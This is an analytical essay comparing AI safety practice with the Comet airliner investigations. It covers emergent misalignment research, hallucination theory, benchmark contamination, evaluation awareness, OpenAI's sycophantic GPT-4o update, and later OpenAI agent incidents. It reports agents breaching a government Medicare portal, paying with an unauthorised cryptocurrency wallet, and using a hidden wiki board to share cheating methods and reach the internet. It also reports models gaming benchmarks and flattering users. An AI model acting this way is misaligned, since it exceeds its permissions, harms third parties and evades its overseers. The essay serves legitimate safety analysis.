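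The dictionary had 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues ran the model on the same questions before and after fine-tuning and picked about 1,000 features that had become more active. To test whether each one caused misbehaviour, they added it to the original model's activations while the model was answering, a technique called steering. Ten features stood out for causing misbehaviour, and subtracting them from misaligned models reduced it. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. In the fine-tuned models they studied, the rise in the toxic persona feature correctly separated every misaligned model from the rest.

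One proposed explanation is that a model develops features for many kinds of speaker, including nasty ones, during its first training on a vast amount of text. On this account, fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice changes the weights in whatever way makes those answers more likely, which can include strengthening the features for a nasty speaker. Because those features also affect answers on other subjects, the model misbehaves there too.

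If this is right, the relevant features should exist before the model is fine-tuned on bad examples. Nadaf tested this by having a model process the same answers twice before such fine-tuning, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions that was similar across four unrelated subjects. Suppressing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while suppressing a random set of the same size made no difference. Adding the original directions to the model that had not been fine-tuned this way produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers.

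These are strong results for one model, but suppressing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which makes it less surprising that the behaviour did not spread. Nadaf also started from a model that had already been trained further as an assistant, so the experiment can't show when the directions formed. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, offer some evidence that the directions come from the text models are first trained on. They found similar features in four other models, and when they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

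### A dispute about what the features are

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil character. They measured how close 822 questions from real chatbot users were to the fine-tuning data, using the model's activations from before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to the data. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and data, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance increased.

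They then compared this with models that had only been told to act evil. If fine-tuning had switched the model to an evil character, the two should behave alike. But on average, the instructed models showed almost no relation between distance and harm, with a correlation of −0.08. The correlation varied widely between models, though. For Olmo, one of the four, it was almost the same under the instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65).

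A result from Li and colleagues is more damaging to the persona account. Earlier work had suggested that the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful answers from harmless ones is much the same whatever data caused the misalignment. Li and colleagues found that removing this direction from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced its misbehaviour, as expected. But when they instead took the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed that from the medical model, the medical model's misbehaviour more than tripled.

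Haseeb and Tahir's *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found more in common between models, but all three models they studied had learned from bad advice. They studied attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. In each model, they replaced the output of five heads with what the original model would have produced.

| Change inside the model | Misaligned answers before | After |
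|---|---|---|
| Nadaf: suppress persona directions during training | 27.7% | 0% |
| Haseeb and Tahir: restore five heads, medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Haseeb and Tahir: restore five heads, financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir: restore five heads, sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% |
| Li and colleagues: remove the medical model's own direction | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Li and colleagues: remove the insecure code model's direction | 4.5% | 15.3% |

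The rates can't be compared between studies, because each used its own questions and scoring. Within each study, the changes show that something in the activations helps cause the misbehaviour. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a persona feature could respond more strongly to questions that resemble the training data. Researchers can now change this behaviour by intervening inside the model, but they don't agree on what they are changing. Emergent misalignment is therefore still hidden because it lacks a theory, though much less so than in early 2025.

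### Why hallucinations arise

Hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that chatbots state with confidence, are a useful contrast because a statistical argument explains many of them without examining the model's internals. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a base model, which has had only its first training on text. They assume that this text contains no errors, so bad data can't explain its hallucinations.

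The argument starts by dividing all plausible answers into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The model gives each answer a probability. A classifier based on these probabilities can then accept an answer as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise.

The next step is to test the judge on a mixture of answers. Half are valid answers drawn from the source of the training text, and half are errors picked at random, so each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The judge accepts an error only if the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|. So every error the judge accepts adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

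The judge can also reject valid answers. This implies errors by the model only if the model is roughly calibrated, meaning that the total probability it gives to the answers above the threshold matches how often they really occur. The remaining probability then has to go to answers below the threshold, and the few valid answers there cannot absorb much of it. Putting the two cases together gives

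error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Ordinary training on text keeps δ small, because a badly calibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

A model that must name a person's birthday, when the date is not in its training text, can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. The judge is then wrong on the valid half of the test and right on the other half, an error rate of one half. With δ at zero, by the formula, the model's error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, which is almost exactly the rate for random guessing.

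The number of facts that appear only once in a body of text gives an estimate of how many it leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model trained on it should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a correction for limited data, which is about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion.

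The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, and leaves other errors unexplained. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that books and articles usually appear in many places, so the theorem gives little reason to expect models to invent references, yet models have been notorious for doing so. The researchers suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database. This is a reasonable explanation, but the theorem does not predict it.

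The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product either, since a program that looks up a fixed list of facts and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that suitable data and training can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. According to Kalai and colleagues, hallucinations persist after further training partly because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score. They report that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, although o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

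Hallucination therefore looks more like the Comet's metal fatigue. Developers know a general process that produces it and which sort of question is risky, but they may not know how bad the problem is for a particular question until they test it. They also do not always need to examine a model's internals to explain a failure.

### What researchers can read in 2026

Wang and colleagues' work on persona features is among the better results in interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour, but they acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could produce it at will, and had copies of the model from just before and just after a short period of training. A developer checking a new model for unknown faults has none of these advantages.

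Neel Nanda, who runs the team at Google DeepMind that studies models' internal mechanisms, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but in an interview with Robert Wiblin he described the field as one useful tool among many. He said that sparse autoencoders had not lived up to early expectations, and that simple probes often do better than elaborate methods. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. Researchers still disagree about sparse autoencoders. *AxBench* reported that even simple baselines steer models better than sparse autoencoders do, while a reply argued that autoencoders can beat those baselines.

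Researchers often test these tools by training a model to hide some behaviour and then checking whether an investigator finds it more easily with the tool than without. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that the results of these tests can vary greatly with how the model was trained, and that a tool that helps find implanted behaviour may not help find behaviour that arises on its own.

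Methods that use a model's internals should also be compared with asking the model to explain itself. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, controls whether a model explains its own behaviour truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every method that used its internals. The cases that matter most for safety are those where the explanation is missing or false, and in these most of the methods did poorly even with full access to the model.

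Some newer methods are promising but untested as detection tools. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to expose a hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger, by fine-tuning the model on examples of a similar behaviour. The investigator has to suspect the behaviour already to supply the examples. Nobody has established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there.

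### Is there a strain gauge or a fatigue curve?

The toxic persona feature is the best candidate for a strain gauge, which can register a change in a cabin before it cracks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice examples or 75 per cent of the code examples were bad. The feature became noticeably more active at only 5 per cent, when the evaluation still found no misaligned answers.

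The researchers knew where to look only because they had already seen the misbehaviour, just as the RAE fitted its gauges near the window corners after the cabin had burst. But Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the 100 whose activity rose most on the training data alone, so a careful investigator might have noticed them without the evaluation.

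A more serious difference is that a strain gauge measures the same quantity wherever an engineer glues it, while a direction in a model's activations has no such general meaning. Li and colleagues showed this when removing the wrong direction made a model worse. Even a reliable reading of the persona feature would not be enough to predict how often a model will misbehave, because nobody has a curve relating the two.

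Li and colleagues' distance measure comes closest to such a curve for emergent misalignment, since it uses measurements available before fine-tuning to predict what happens afterwards. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict results on individual questions. Li and colleagues' correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well their method predicts, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-performing layer of each model. It also describes an ordering rather than a rate, whereas a fatigue curve lets an engineer estimate that a part will last about 3,000 cycles.

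Distance from the training data also predicted almost none of the variation caused by small changes in wording. Adding a random fragment or two to the end of a question barely alters its meaning, yet the question's average harm score varied by 50 to 75 points out of 100, depending on the fragment. A direction that the researchers fitted specially predicted this variation better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. Fatigue life can also vary widely, but engineers expect the kinds of factors behind that variation, such as slightly thinner sheet, to matter.

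For hallucination, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text is more like stress in metal fatigue, because it can be measured in advance and the theorem uses it to calculate a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues add that later experiments largely support the relationship. However, the relationship describes base models, which few people use, and it predicts the error rate over many facts, not the answer to any one question.

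### Can a model be understood in parts?

A critic could object that the whole comparison overlooks how aircraft are built. An airliner has many parts, but engineers can understand and test each one separately. A system built around an AI model has few parts, and the most important is the model itself, which is a black box. On this view, most failures would occur inside the model, where safety engineering can do little.

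The Comet's history partly answers this objection, because being able to take the aircraft apart helped engineers less than the objection implies, and general laws helped them more. De Havilland's separate tests of window panels and a section of cabin missed a danger that the RAE found by testing a complete cabin. Engineers could make sense of the RAE's result because the same law related stress to fatigue life in a small laboratory specimen and in a corner of the finished aircraft.

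Models also have parts that researchers can examine and exchange. Haseeb and Tahir studied a model with 576 attention heads and changed less than 1 per cent of them. Three of the five most important heads were in the same places in all three misaligned versions. Moving the output of those three heads from one version to another reproduced between 59 and 119 per cent of the original effect on which answers the model preferred. These results suggest that the model's parts are not completely tangled together.

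But this reply has limits. The experiment used nine questions and one small model, and between 11 and 23 per cent of answers were still misaligned after the change. Haseeb and Tahir also found the heads by working backwards from misbehaviour already observed. An aircraft maker can reject a weak rivet before building anything, because a specification sets the load the rivet must carry. An attention head gets its function from training, and there is no specification for testing it on its own.

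## Can AI tests mislead as the Comet's did?

Developers judge a model mainly by evaluating it as a whole, since nobody can yet certify it part by part. De Havilland also trusted a test, which gave a misleading result in 1953 because the company used an incomplete, pre-loaded specimen. AI developers seem safer from this mistake because they can test the exact weights they release, but an evaluation can still mislead them if its questions or conditions differ from those in actual use.

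### Test questions in the training data

Developers use a benchmark score to estimate how well a model will do on similar new questions. The estimate goes wrong if the training data included the test questions and their answers, because the model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of new questions and has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of the test. Its score will be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72 per cent.

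AI tests can mislead without any cheating, because developers train on much of the public web and people post benchmarks there. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, consists of 500 real software problems whose fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company checked could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. In one task, the automatic tests required a setting that was not in the instructions. GPT-5.2 supplied it after recalling, in its written reasoning, which version of the software introduced it. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

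*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) measured leakage in four base models. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although the input contained none of them. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the official answer. Two models even copied a typing error, "examble", from the original.

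ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, made by the Chinese company Baidu, had the highest average score of the four models over 20 benchmarks, at 85.17. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, its average fell to 68.55, the lowest of the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The table gives ERNIE's results on three of the benchmarks, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | Questions leaked | Original score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Score on the remaining questions alone |
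|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions with no detected leak as on the whole test. Either it could have solved most of the leaked questions anyway, or it had also been trained on the remaining ones without reproducing them. So the fall from first place to last shows how much of its score came from leaked questions, but not how far the score overstates its ability.

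*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring the overstatement, using a controlled trial. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus the full contents of six benchmarks, repeated three times. The exposed copy averaged 53.27 per cent on those benchmarks, and the clean copy 42.47 per cent. On two of the six, the exposed copy also beat a third copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples. But exposure did not guarantee right answers. It raised the score on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest for schools, from 21.67 to only 40 per cent, and made no difference on another contest.

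Testers can also look for contamination by altering familiar tasks. Qin and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. The score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, dropped from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a newsletter article, had described DeepSWE's problems as unlikely to be in training data. The drop does not prove that they were, because a developer can tune a model to a style of task without using the test itself, and the altered tasks may be harder.

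Contamination is the closest match to pre-loading among the ways an AI test can mislead. In both cases, something that happened before the test changed the specimen, so it did better than an unexposed one would have. But pre-loading made the nose section different from the aircraft in service, whereas customers receive the same contaminated model that the developer tested and ask it different questions. That difference makes contamination harder to fix. De Havilland could have made its specimen more representative by loading every new cabin to 2 P, but no developer can train a model on every question that users will ask.

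De Havilland also knew what it had done to the nose section, even if it underestimated the effect. A developer may not know everything in its model's training data, and an outside tester knows less. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that nobody can certify a benchmark as clean when it is released, because any later training run can introduce contamination. Only the company that trained the model is well placed to disclose the contamination, and that company usually publishes the score.

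### Models that can tell a test from real use

Even new questions can give misleading results if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". Joe Needham and colleagues first measured it systematically in 2025, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated their method.

The newer study collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, such as chats and coding sessions. The researchers asked 12 models whether each record came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones. Needham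 and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83.

These figures show what models can do when asked directly, but not how often they notice a test unprompted or whether noticing changes their behaviour. In one part of the study, six models also mistook real coding conversations for tests about half the time. A model that often makes this mistake cannot reliably save its good behaviour for tests.

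Developers now report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did. Such remarks are an uncertain measure of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model made about 30 per cent more of them than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model worded them.

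Anthropic also examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator used interpretability tools to study records of automated safety tests, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this appeared to influence a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 per cent of the records reached that level, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, and complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how Mythos 5.2's behaviour changed as a result.

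That complaint is fair, because even the direction of the effect is uncertain. As Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues note, a model may behave well because its situation looks like a test, or behave badly because a simulation has no real consequences. Without an estimate of the effect, a reader cannot tell whether to trust the safety results less or more. Researchers can look for the effect by suppressing the activations linked to test awareness and running the test again. Several groups have found that this changes behaviour relevant to safety. Comparing companies would also require common measures, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use different ones.

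In some cases, developers have already lost evidence because a model recognised that it was being tested. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results from staged scenarios about blackmail and other crimes. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, and the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers.

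The text of a test often differs from that of an ordinary request, and training can make a model's output depend on that difference, even if nobody intends it to. The Comet tests had no equivalent problem. A crack in a cabin wall grows according to the stress, the metal and the surroundings, whether the cabin is pressurised for a test or a flight. The RAE could therefore make its test more faithful by making the loads more realistic.

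Volkswagen's diesel cars are a better engineering parallel, since their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, and investigators could find it in the program. Nobody can yet search a model's weights for such a rule in the same way.

### Variation between training runs

A test may also fail to distinguish two models that behave differently in use. Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ always equals x₂ in both the training data and the test. All pairs of weights that add up to 1 then give the same predictions and the same score. But if a user later enters x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, a model with weights 1 and 0 predicts 1, while a model with weights 0 and 1 predicts 0.

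*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification. The data and training method leave many sets of weights that score equally well, and which one training finds depends on chance. Much of that chance comes from the seed, a number that sets random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Evaluation awareness is a worrying case because a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test could get the same score as one that always behaves well.

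How much training runs vary depends on the method and the measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds and tested the resulting models on the same 1,000 questions. The scores varied about twice as much as the 3.4 points expected from the choice of questions alone. The researchers had previously compared training methods by differences smaller than this variation. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three runs of a simple method scored between 52.0 and 52.2 per cent, while four runs of a more elaborate method ranged from 66.5 to 69.9 per cent.

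All these experiments involved fine-tuning, but *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined nine full training runs of a very small language model that differed in seed, data order or starting weights. On one task, accuracy fell below chance for a while during training, and in seven of the runs its lowest point ranged from 14.7 to 36.3 per cent. This wide spread describes unfinished models, however. Much less is known about the largest models because, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes, retraining them with new seeds costs too much.

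Fatigue life varied between Comet cabins, but copies of a released model have identical weights, so a test of one copy is a test of them all. Similar variation arises when a developer trains a new version, even with the same method and data, so a good result for the old weights is only indirect evidence about the new ones.

Identical copies of a model also have a disadvantage, because an input that causes one to fail can cause all the others to fail at the same time. In an aircraft fleet whose cabins vary, the weakest cabin fails first and gives some warning about the rest.

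A single model can still give different answers to the same question, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Testers can easily measure this variation by repeating the test. *Jais 3* (2026) reports three runs of each benchmark on an Arabic model, also called Jais 3. Almost 90 per cent of the results varied by less than one point. The largest variation, a standard deviation of up to 4.2 points, came from a benchmark with only 100 questions.

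### A fresh and complete specimen

The British rules of 1956 called for testing a fresh and complete cabin. For AI, a fresh test would use questions that the model and its developers had not seen, and a complete one would examine the whole product under realistic conditions.

OpenAI recommends private questions to keep a test fresh and gives the example of GDPval, a benchmark of work tasks that professionals write privately and trained reviewers grade. But *Benchmark Contamination* distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private test set addresses only one. Its categories need more work, since two outside coders who applied them to developers' documents often disagreed. Its warning is sound, though, because a model can find the answers during the test itself. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding company Cursor,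 examined a model that had access to the web and the software's revision history. In 63 per cent of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, the model had looked up the published fix. Its scores dropped sharply when Cursor closed off both sources.

New questions do not make a test reliable if the answers are marked wrongly. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but later estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published ranking should come with an audit trail that includes checks for leaks and errors and a second score on any cleaner subset of questions. This modest reform would let readers discount suspect scores. New tests also cost money, and *GardenBench* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking leading models rises between threefold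 and eighteenfold each year.

An AI product often includes more than the model's weights. Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos, and Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in the previous version, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on a benchmark of computer tasks because its safeguards interfered with harmless work. Anthropic published both scores, which comes close to testing the complete specimen. Customers need the result with safeguards, but assessing the worst the model could do if the safeguards failed requires the result without them.

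A realistic test should judge work as people would in practice. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, compared SWE-bench Verified's automatic marking with the judgement of software maintainers. The maintainers would have rejected many of the solutions that passed. Human feedback might have improved the work, so METR does not conclude that the models lack the ability to do better, but it warns that the benchmark score can exaggerate how useful the models are.

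OpenAI researchers have tried to make tests more realistic by using real conversations instead of invented scenarios. They remove the last reply and have the new model write another. But when Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues replaced the last nine messages of conversations this way, traces of the model that wrote the original replies still affected how test-like the conversations appeared. Such tests also cover only the faults their designers decide to score, and OpenAI's checks before release had no specific measure for the excessive flattery in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

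## Are AI failures discovered through accidents?

OpenAI learned of the flattery in its GPT-4o update after release, just as the Comet's weakness became known after the aircraft entered service. AI developers also learn of failures from their own monitoring, from outside researchers who look for problems, and from tests that catch some faults before release. Which of these methods works depends largely on how visible the failure is.

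### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI published a short account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them whether or not they are right. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, so OpenAI considered the fault potentially dangerous as well as annoying.

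OpenAI had trained the update partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One of the update's several changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its first account, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, it added an early assessment that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

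Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. If feedback makes up a share w of the total, the candid answer earns 8 − 3w and the flattering one 6 + 3w, so training favours flattery once w exceeds one third. If w starts at 0, a single change that adds 0.2 still leaves the candid answer ahead, but two such changes raise w to 0.4, and training then favours flattery.

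The update passed the tests that OpenAI relied on most. Results generally looked good on its offline evaluations, which are prepared sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

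Adding more users to the A/B test would not have helped much. The test measured approval through thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and OpenAI had just trained the model to win approval. If people enjoy flattery in the short run, a larger test would produce the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users soon complained that the model had become obsequious. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in general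 use for about two days before the first correction and about four days before OpenAI removed it.

BOAC acted faster than OpenAI, stopping its Comet flights on the night of the Naples crash in 1954. A crash is obvious without studying usage data. But once OpenAI decided to act, it had a large advantage because it could restore the exact weights of a model whose behaviour it already knew. BOAC had no earlier Comet known to be sound, so after the Elba crash it had to rely on modifications.

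The two decisions to go ahead look more alike. The Air Safety Board had told the Minister in writing that the Calcutta and Elba crashes might share an unknown cause, and OpenAI's testers had reported a vague unease. In each case, the people deciding gave more weight to reassuring results than to a doubt that nobody could make specific. OpenAI had less excuse, since it could have delayed the update with little harm while it tested for a fault that its staff had already discussed.

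AI developers learn from sudden, widely visible failures in service much as aircraft makers did, and they can often respond sooner. ChatGPT's increased flattery was easy to notice partly because it arrived all at once, so users could compare Friday's version with the one they had used on Wednesday. If the same increase had been spread over ten updates, fewer people would have noticed it and complained.

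### Agents that caused trouble during tests

OpenAI's more recent failures involve agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as web browsers and programming software. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had described 19 cases of misbehaviour on a public page by 16 October 2026. The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

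The four cases that OpenAI added in October all happened in June, but the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on 26 June, a model needed to buy something for its task and paid with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both models wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and in it each questioned whether it should go ahead before doing so.

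The evidence was on the company's own computers in June, in plain English, but nobody had read it, or nobody had read it with this question in mind. In the hospital case, OpenAI used a second model to grade the first one's work. The grading model accepted some answers and rejected others, but didn't consistently flag how the agent had got them. The Comet's inspectors could not physically reach a crack under a bolt head, whereas OpenAI's difficulty was the volume of its records. That is a more hopeful problem, because a company can search its records again when it learns what to look for.

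The company did that in the best-documented case, the breach of an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs.

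On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

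The breach went unrecorded for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell the agency. Better monitoring could shorten the first delay, but the second had nothing to do with detection and would have been shorter under a firm rule on notifying victims.

Outside researchers made another case public. OpenAI's agents had used DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German website for software developers, as a message board. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Other reports put the number at about 15,000. The researchers found the posts by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, and published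 their findings in early September.

| Failure | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | from 24 April 2025 | by 27 April | within days | users |
| Posts on the German wiki | from May 2026 | some weeks before September | early September | outside researchers |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | by 12 August | late September | the Australian government |
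| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June 2026 | September | October | OpenAI |

OpenAI already knew about the wiki when the researchers published. It said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The Comet investigation suggests that this is a poor reason. The RAE learned so much from the Naples crash because it resembled the Elba crash. Outsiders who hear of only one case from each group of similar failures cannot tell whether a repair has worked.

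On 16 September the company published six reports and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered such events. Until that changes, the public will learn about failures inside AI companies mostly from what the companies choose to publish and what outsiders happen to find.

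The six cases in those reports all arose during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. This complicates the idea that testing before release is the safe alternative to discovering failures through accidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes agents that were supposed to answer cybersecurity questions but set up a secret message board to share ways of cheating. They used it throughout May and June and eventually found a way onto the internet, and OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks.

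The RAE tested its Comet in water so that a bursting cabin would hurt nobody. An AI agent connected to the internet can harm strangers while its developer is still testing it. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all of that activity. This makes its tests more like the RAE's water tank test, but an agent without internet access is also less representative of the product.

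### What incident databases can count

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures so that others can learn from them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news articles. It calls an event an incident if an AI system has caused harm and a hazard if harm is only plausible. For example, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is listed as an incident. OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), which covers safety tests in which models hid their aims, is listed as a hazard. A program writes the explanation of each label from the news coverage, so an entry directs readers to reports but should not count as separate evidence that they are right.

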